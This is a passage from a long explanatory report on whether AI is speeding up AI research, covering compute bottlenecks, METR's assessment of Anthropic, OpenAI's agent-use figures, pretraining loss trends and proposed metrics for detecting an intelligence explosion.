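Naam's larger gap is probably closer to the truth about the recent past, since it accounts for the parts of research that AI was not speeding up. But it averages over a period when AI's help was growing quickly. A company that handed most of its research to AI would no longer be limited by how much faster its staff could work. The feedback loop could then become several times stronger within a few generations of models, unless something else limited it.

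### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Computing power is the most likely limit on fast AI research. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and they need to run many tests. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and most of the rest for experiments.

A million AI researchers would be much less useful if they all had to wait for the same chips. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) describes this possible bottleneck as one of the main points on which experts disagree. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a lab spends a third of its research budget on staff and the rest on computing power. It then gets a thousand times as much research labour but no more chips.

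| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | about 175-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 0 | none |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected figures on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two can easily replace each other, the labs should have used far more computing power per researcher as a result, and they did. In this version of the analysis, the elasticity was about 2.6.

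The second version counts how many full-size experiments a lab can run. If a lab gets ten times as many chips, but its best models also take ten times as much computing power to train, that number stays the same. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet the labs did not shift their spending towards researchers. The estimated elasticity was roughly zero, which would mean that extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments.

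The same data from four companies therefore support both the top row of the table and the bottom one. Which row is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and we can't determine that from past spending. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They suggest that a lab could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results, or more cheaply, ask its managers how much they would gain from twice as much of each.

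Some reasons for optimism about substitution don't depend on these data. A lab with a fixed number of chips can't keep training larger models, so its full-size experiments would at least stop needing more computing power. Every gain in efficiency also lets it train a model of a given ability with less computing power. And a researcher with a thousand times as long to think could choose experiments more carefully and stop failing ones sooner. Nobody has shown that these savings, though real, would amount to a factor of a hundred. OpenAI's small increase in experiments per researcher fits the more pessimistic version, though the company may have had other reasons for it.

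### Efficiency gains that appear only at large scale

A lab without new chips faces another difficulty if better algorithms work well only on very large models. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues checked that figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed important innovations of that period from small models, one at a time, and measured how much more computing power each model then needed. Together, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from published studies brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

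Most of the missing progress depended on model size. The largest part came from the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage is modest in small models and grows with model size. By including effects like this, Gundlach and colleagues could explain an almost 7,000-fold gain for the largest models. They estimate recent progress in pretraining at about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for large ones.

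Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show why this matters. Suppose that capability equals training computing power multiplied by efficiency, but efficiency counts only until it equals the amount of computing power. A lab with 100 units of computing power and an efficiency of 10 has a capability of 1,000. Raising efficiency to 100 increases capability to 10,000. Raising efficiency further, even to a million, adds nothing because the lab doesn't have the computing power to use it.

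If AI is at all like this, every return in the earlier table is too high for a lab with a fixed number of chips, because some of what looked like progress in algorithms came from using more computing power. The value of 6.5 used to calculate the 15 percent threshold would also be too high, since that value is based on the assumption that better algorithms raise a model's score as much as an equal increase in computing power does. Halving it would raise the threshold to about 31 percent.

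Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual assumption is wrong, but they offer a reason why the effect might not last. Labs have been training larger and larger models, so they have had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. A lab that could not get more chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. This is a sensible reply, and economists have seen inventors in other fields look for ways to use less of whatever is scarce. But it is a prediction about research that labs have had little reason to do, and it doesn't show that the small-scale gains exist.

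### Picking the easy apples

AI might also run out of improvements it can find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, 2026) compares research to picking apples. An AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but can only reach a certain height, while people pick slowly but can reach higher. Once the agent has stripped the lower branches, more time and more agents bring in almost nothing.

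METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) reports a test in which an AI agent met diminishing returns. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. METR calls the budget at which people and agents achieve the same speed-up the expenditure horizon. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

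The agent's curve comes from a single run, and volunteers had already searched NanoGPT thoroughly for improvements. A fresh problem might have many more easy improvements left to find. METR notes that reports of AI making new discoveries in optimisation are skewed the other way, because people publish the successes and leave out the failures.

The apple-picking model suggests that using more copies of the same AI would bring limited gains, but it is a weaker argument against an intelligence explosion in general, because each new generation of AI can reach apples that the last one couldn't. Progress then depends on how much higher each generation reaches and how many apples are there. Tadepalli adds that the model treats AI labour as plentiful, so it leaves out the gains that a lab gets from making each agent cheaper to run.

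Naam reaches a similar conclusion about large numbers of agents working in parallel. He distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. If output grows with the square root of the number of agents, doubling it takes four times as many agents. If output grows with the tenth root, doubling it takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output. The clearest experiments he found tested whether more agents can solve harder problems, and they showed logarithmic returns or worse. Such returns would be too weak to keep up with research in which each doubling of efficiency takes a fixed percentage more work than the last.

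This evidence is stronger for single hard problems than for research as a whole. Naam agrees that a large group of agents can solve many separate problems faster, and an AI lab has thousands of such problems. He also mentions the method's best-known success so far, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Around 10,000 agents worked on it at the same time during an 88-hour run, but we can't tell from one success how much the last 9,000 contributed.

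### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies most of these estimates, has long argued that economies are limited by their weak links, the tasks that slow down all the others. In a 2019 paper with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, he applied this idea to the automation of invention. According to the summary in New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022), they found that growth accelerates rapidly if machines can do all of the inventing, but stays steady if people still have to do an important enough part of it.

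How much a bottleneck slows research depends on how easily other work can make up for it. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of research tasks and its labour is unlimited. In Tadepalli's model, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, the lab could do at most about 370 times as much research as its people could alone. With an elasticity of 0.3, the limit is 27 times. Either would be an enormous change, but growth stops accelerating as the lab gets close to the limit.

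The reply is that the limit rises as new models take over more of the tasks. With an elasticity of 0.61, the limit is about 134,000 times when AI does 99 percent of tasks. Tadepalli's capability return of 3.45 suggests that AI has been taking over tasks more than fast enough that the remaining ones would not prevent an explosion.

That estimate assumes that the length of a task is a good guide to whether AI can do it. Some short tasks, such as deciding which of two promising projects to drop, may be harder to automate than long ones. Naam notes that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding test results had suggested. If the last tasks are hard for reasons other than length, the recent trend is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do them.

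### Data and money

AI progress depends on training data as well as algorithms and chips. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of web text and better examples for the later stages of training. Filtering is largely a one-time gain. If Millidge is right, AI could speed up progress only as fast as it could supply better data. Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most new algorithms let a model learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less of a problem.

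AI can already make some of its own training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of mathematics, where an AI can invent many problems, keep the solutions that are verified as correct and train the next model on them. Developers also build simulated settings in which a model can practise a task many times and get a score. The writer Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many of these settings as people do now. He thinks AI research suits this kind of practice as well as mathematics does.

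This argument is less convincing for choosing a research direction, because the results may take months to appear and may depend on many other decisions. So a shortage of data is more likely to limit how widely AI improves than to stop it from improving at all.

Money could limit the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and much of that growth came from higher spending. A company that spent $10 billion a year and tripled its spending annually would be spending more than $2 trillion a year after five years. The economist Basil Halperin calls this running out of GDP. Local opposition is another obstacle, and led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

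A shortage of new chips would matter most to a self-improvement loop that was too weak to sustain itself. According to Naam, Anthropic says more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. Some of AI's help has apparently gone into offsetting the rising difficulty of research. If the chip supply stopped growing, AI would have to make up for that too.

The most direct evidence about bottlenecks comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that conclusion. Hyperdimensional reports that critics also pointed to Anthropic's spending on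 computing power, which seems to have grown even faster than the abilities of its models. If so, the lack of visible bottlenecks may show only that Anthropic kept overcoming them by buying more computing power.

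## What AI has done to the pace of AI research so far

In early 2025 AI seemed to make skilled programmers slower. METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, who listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use it, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The slowdown is out of date because it came from the models of that time, but the developers' mistake is still relevant, since much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

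METR began a second study that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. By then people relied on AI so much that the method had started to fail. A developer who gains a lot from AI has good reason to turn down a study that may forbid it, or to hold back the tasks where it helps most. METR (2026) concluded in February that the true speed-up could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment, and began changing the design. METR also noted that month that running agents in parallel makes time harder to measure. If a developer starts four agents and answers email while they work, it is unclear how long any one task took.

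So there is no clean experiment on the models of 2026. Most of the evidence comes from the AI companies' own records.

### What the companies count

Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code before the company introduced its coding agent in February 2025, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Maker's Code*. The share passed 80 percent in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years before it rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it. It rose faster in 2026, when Claude began to work alone for longer. That timing makes it hard to doubt that AI caused the increase. But the figure measures only the quantity of code, and Anthropic itself calls it "almost certainly an overstatement"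 of the gain in productivity.

We might learn something about research even from an inflated count. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold increase in code, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher gets done. For example, suppose coding accounts for a third of a researcher's output and the rest of the work continues as before. In a common economic formula, eight times as much code then doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion, which depends on the doubtful assumption that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025.

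Doubling each researcher's output would less than double the pace of AI progress, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast if staff did everything four times as fast. If smaller gains scale in the same way, staff who worked twice as fast would make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

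Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Another Claude model judged whether the person or the AI had proposed the better next step. Clauday reports that the AI won a meaningful share of these comparisons. This is weak evidence, because a Claude model may rate suggestions like Claude's more highly, and a step that looks better may not work better. The test also covered only decisions within a project, not which project to pursue.

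Anthropic had reasons to present striking figures. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion and urging an industry-wide pause. Rapid progress helps justify both the valuation and the pause.

OpenAI's most detailed account is *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026. Until June, the company's research staff worked more hours than their AI agents did. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. These figures measure what goes into the research, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to them as one that succeeds.

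OpenAI also found that its agents' success rate rose between January and July on tasks of several levels of difficulty, although an AI system did the grading and OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. A more modest piece of evidence is that researchers were asking one another for less technical help. Posts in one of the main support channels declined, fewer people came to several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements.

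The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so AI may be only part of the reason. Computing power was still scarce. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons that month, the computing power for training Astra-class models fell by 59 percent within a week, and work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity.

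OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because the work that AI can't do takes up a growing share of researchers' time. OpenAI also has an interest in the results, because it promised an "automated research intern" by September 2026, which it says it has achieved, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Code and agent-hours measure how much work a company does, not how fast its models improve. METR tried to measure the speed of improvement in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training methods, computing power, headcount and use of AI. The team also held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but it did get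 free use of Anthropic's models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen by roughly 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with roughly 15 before. The new pace is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how METR analyses the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the speed-up. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.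 METR's overall judgement, which covers only well-specified tasks, is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

METR's estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. It is higher than the figure of 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier because it includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

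METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. That would mean AI adds about 11 points a year on the index, and Anthropic would be gaining about 18 a year without it. METR is confident that the computing power used for training did not start growing faster, which rules out one rival explanation. But it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

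There is much less public evidence for the 80 percent than for the speed-up. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but they are hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and one person's productivity gain doesn't translate directly into the same gain for the whole company. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and its framing. Staff also told METR that AI still helps mainly as an assistant and makes few fully independent contributions.

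METR lists reasons why its estimate of the speed-up might be too high or too low. It might be too high because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It might be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

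Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that this had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. His reason is fair, but the public must rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Even full access would not settle everything, because researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret the hidden evidence.

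Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). A private version put its central estimate only just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic benefits from looking fast, but it also had a reason to report a low number, because a high one could trigger its own safety commitments.

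### A speed-up that had happened before

The pace of AI progress had already roughly doubled before AI was doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time that companies introduced reasoning models. These models are trained through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to work through a problem before answering. In another Epoch AI analysis, three of four measures of capability sped up. The exception was a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it may have missed a change.

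The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, used this history to question METR's explanation. Split by company, the 2024 data show that the acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once, at different times, and Anthropic then took the lead. Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reasoning training later.

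This is a serious alternative, and METR partly agrees with it, attributing much of the acceleration in late 2025 to other causes. The two explanations differ over 2026. METR thinks AI's contribution has grown since late 2025, and it has seen internal data that nostalgebraist has not. But the public can't check whether those data rule out a late start with reasoning models.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a mixture also fits well. In this version, scores jump with the arrival of Mythos, a larger family of Claude models, and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before, or about 25 points a year. A jump alone does not fit. With so few models, most of them close together in time, the graph can't separate a larger model from better research methods.

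### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, has grown even faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, down from its original estimate of seven months.

A horizon that keeps doubling every 3.6 months is growing exponentially at a constant rate. Growth accelerated when the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, and Epoch AI dates part of that change to October 2024, again around the time reasoning models appeared. The horizon also measures what models can do, not how much AI contributed to making them.

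A longer time horizon on tests does not guarantee that AI can do equally long tasks at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than the trend would predict. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real research is messier. This makes time horizons a less reliable guide to how much research AI can take over. The comparison is weaker evidence about the pace of AI progress itself, because it covers only a few months and people may choose different tasks as they learn what AI is good at.

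### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to be an assistant. Small differences in this loss separate a chatbot from a system that solves famous mathematical problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki released a record of the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent. GPT-4 reached 0.91, or about 40 percent, and OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8, or above 45 percent.

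Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. The rate should have slowed, because each further fall of the same size normally takes many times more computing power than the last.

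The factor of seven depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress during that time came mostly from later stages of training, including reasoning. Before this plateau, loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. That is at least half the new yearly pace, so pretraining progress is now at most about twice as fast as it was then.

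gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work. It then solved the problem with a model known as Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared around March 2026, almost exactly when the line bends. On this account, OpenAI first released a backlog of ordinary human research and then made use of computing power that it had been unable to use before. gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but it fits the timing well. A backlog can be used only once, so the explanation would look much worse if loss were still falling this fast at the end of 2027.

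Part of the bend might also come from the measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. The models also don't all divide text into tokens the same way. If a newer model uses longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and its loss can stay level even as the model improves. That could have hidden some progress after GPT-4 and made the earlier period look slower than it was.

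Anthropic's own record, published on 4 December, also shows loss falling over time. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. This omission matters because OpenAI's models improved greatly while their loss plateaued.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

These observations could reflect more output per worker, a one-off speed-up, acceleration driven by more spending, or self-sustaining acceleration. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different expectations. The table uses Anthropic's rough pace of 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year since then.

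| Explanation | What would happen next | What would happen if staff and computing power stopped growing |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises only output per worker | Code and experiments keep increasing, but scores return to about 15 points a year | Progress slows |
| A new method or larger model gives a one-off speed-up | The pace settles, perhaps at 15 after a jump or at 29 after a lasting change | Progress slows |
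| More spending feeds the acceleration | The pace keeps rising for as long as spending grows fast enough | The acceleration stops |
| The acceleration is self-sustaining | The pace keeps rising | The pace still keeps rising |

Lines of code, tokens and agent-hours could rise under any of these explanations, so counting them can't show which is right. Anthropic's index scores are more informative. If the pace has doubled, something more than output per worker has changed. If the lowest of METR's alternative estimates, 1.1, is correct, little besides output per worker may have changed.

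Spending is harder to rule out. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. This revenue pays for more chips. Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the overall growth rate rose partly because Anthropic became a larger share of the total.

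METR's finding that training compute did not start growing faster is the best evidence against this explanation at Anthropic. But the company's computing power could have kept growing at the old rate, so the finding does not show that Anthropic would have sped up without buying more chips. It also doesn't cover other things a company can buy, such as the computing power that runs its agents.

We can only tell a one-off speed-up from a continuing one by waiting for later results. If reasoning training or a larger model caused the change at Anthropic, its scores should keep rising by no more than about 29 points a year. A second doubling, with no new training method to explain it, would be much stronger evidence that each generation of AI is speeding up the next. The recent rise in some growth rates that METR mentions could be an early sign of this, but METR could not publish enough detail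 for others to judge.

Even a second doubling would not show that the loop could sustain itself, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep adding computing power. A company could come closer to an answer by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams and last year's to others, keeping their staff and chips the same. Comparing how much the teams improved its training methods would show how much research effort a better model adds, and whether that comes near the 15 percent per index point that Cunningham and colleagues calculated the loop would need. Neither company has published such a comparison.

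## Whether an explosion could be forecast or detected early

A forecast of an intelligence explosion is testable only if it includes a quantity to measure, a level it must reach, and a date. Good gave only a rough date for the machine that would start the explosion. Some recent forecasts are more specific. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. People could more or less agree on whether that had happened, but it is a forecast of automation and could come true even while progress was slowing.

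Forethought estimates how fast progress would be once AI has taken over AI research, giving a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one. Nobody can score this forecast yet because AI hasn't taken over the research. A single outcome couldn't refute it either, because it leaves a 40 percent chance that progress would be slower.

### What three months of growth can show

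The strictest claim is that AI progress will follow a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited stretch can confirm or exclude this unless we assume what form the curve takes. If f(A) is the speed of progress when the technology is at level A, and A₀ is the level today, the time left until infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If AI at capability level A improves at a rate f(A), each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and the integral adds up these times for every level above today's. If the total is finite, growth is singular, meaning that A would become infinite in a finite time. But the total depends on f(A) at levels AI hasn't reached, where researchers can't yet measure it.

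Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure reaches about 310 times its starting level after a year and about 81 million times after two, but stays finite at every later date. Many readers of the economic models would take the first three months for the start of a curve heading to infinity, and another curve could start the same way, then steepen much more sharply and reach infinity within the year.

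A longer record doesn't remove the problem. Suppose researchers measure the elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to the level of technology, A, which is the percentage by which progress speeds up when A rises by 1%. If the speed is proportional to A^1.1, the elasticity is always 1.1, and A becomes infinite in a finite time. If the speed is proportional to A log A, the elasticity falls slowly towards 1 as A grows, and A never becomes infinite in a finite time. Both elasticities are 1.1 when A is about 22,000, so even a perfect measurement at that level couldn't show which kind of growth is under way.

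Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but suggests also watching how it changes. He thinks governments could require leading labs to report their generation times, with separate figures for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows. If a lab's generations took 6 months, then 5, then a little over 4, and each continued to take five-sixths as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into three years. If they instead took 6, 5, 4.5 and 4.25 months and settled towards 4, the lab would never complete more than three a year, and singular growth would be impossible however large the gain from each generation.

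The first few figures in these two series are nearly the same, so reports of generation times alone can't settle the question either. But engineers may know why a step can't get shorter, perhaps because a training run needs a minimum time, and that knowledge applies to future generations. Release dates would be a poor substitute for reported generation times, since a company can release several models from one training run or keep a model to itself.

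### A threshold that researchers can measure

Self-sustaining acceleration is easier to test because it is a claim about a particular time. It could begin in 2027 and end in 2029, so measurements from different years could disagree and both be right. Believers and sceptics could use the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated to commit to dated predictions. For example, they could predict whether, by the end of 2027, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index will add at least 15 percent to some leading lab's research effort. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure for the period up to mid-2026 was 9 percent.

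No company is likely to freeze its staff and chips as an experiment, so researchers have to infer the result from separate measurements. One of these is the return to research, which is usually calculated by assuming steady progress. That assumption would fail if an acceleration began. Effort would jump first and efficiency would catch up later, so the estimate would be too low just when people most needed a warning. Cunningham and colleagues list a method for measuring the return during an acceleration as future work.

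Even a sound method might give little warning. In the Jones model with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, progress sustains its own acceleration, but after a year the pace is only about 7 percent higher. METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace was far too imprecise to detect a rise that small.

In the much faster scenario that Chan, Winter and colleagues described in September 2026, the pace more than doubles within eleven months, an increase that METR's method could probably detect. About six and a half months later, the pace is over ten times the original. METR's investigation of Anthropic took two and a half months, so a government that waited for a similar one would have about four months left to act.

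### What companies could publish

Much of the uncertainty is about figures that AI labs already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues single out three: how fast efficiency is growing inside the labs, how the labs divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI for research, and how much AI contributes to discoveries. They found no public data on how much labs spend on running AI for their own research.

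A hypothetical lab shows how much that missing figure matters. In one year its staff doubles, its computing power for experiments triples, and its computing power for running AI researchers grows a hundredfold. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of total effort by weighting each input's growth rate by its share of spending. If staff account for 30 percent of spending, AI researchers for 2 percent and experiments for the rest, total effort grows about 2.8-fold. If the AI researchers' share is 10 percent instead, with staff still at 30 percent, total effort grows about 3.8-fold. If efficiency triples in both cases, the return to research is about 1.05 in the first and 0.83 in the second, so whether it is above or below 1 depends on the AI researchers' share of spending, which is unpublished.

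Outsiders can measure some algorithmic progress. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and efficiency may improve at a different rate for the largest models.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader list of 14 metrics for companies, governments and independent researchers to track. The table gives five, with another possible cause for each change.

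| What to track | Change to expect as AI takes over research | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes on computing power | Rises | Chips become more expensive |
| Computing power used to run AI inside the company | Rises | Staff use AI more but waste much of it |
| Number of human researchers | Falls | The company runs short of money |
| AI working alone compared with teams that include people | AI alone does better | The test tasks happen to suit AI |
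| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Falls faster each year | The company hires more people |

Most of the 14 metrics cover how much of the work AI has taken over and whether people can still oversee it. Only the last one in the table directly tracks the pace of progress. A company could therefore see nearly every other warning sign without any acceleration, as in the imaginary lab that automates all its research and still slows down. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together because each has weaknesses that others can make up for. They suggest that companies report commercially sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and that the public might see only industry-wide totals.

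### Experiments instead of more history

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing records. Studies often estimate research effort from the number of published papers on language models, but that leaves out ideas from other fields. The transformer, for example, uses a type of connection inspired by computer vision research. Counting only AI labs' staff and chips leaves out universities, where effort has probably grown more slowly, so the true return on research effort may be higher than estimated.

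By contrast, another correction lowers the estimated returns. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research effort. Under a standard economic formula, adding AI researchers without adding chips would then have only about a third of the effect it would otherwise have, which brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the return below 1.

Because existing records can't settle whether that formula applies, Ho and Whitfill propose three kinds of experiment:

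- Researchers could vary algorithms and training data separately, to find out how much progress really came from better data. If most of it did, an explosion driven by software would be less likely.
- A lab could run the randomised test of computing power that Cunningham and colleagues also suggest.
- Researchers could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of chips would hold research back less.

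The last experiment would be the most informative about a lab that can't get more chips, but few organisations could afford it because it requires training runs as large as those of the leading companies. Randomised trials with people have become difficult too, as METR found with its software developers. Ho and Whitfill themselves doubt that experiments will settle everything, because researchers would still need a model to turn the results into a forecast.

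A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay was reposted, suggested studying what stops AI from doing research tasks, such as its need for huge amounts of data or its inability to keep learning on the job. This would help predict when AI could take over the research, but Ho and Whitfill's experiments would still be needed to study how the pace of research would change afterwards.

### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

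In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions (METR 2025). Respondents estimated the probability that "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

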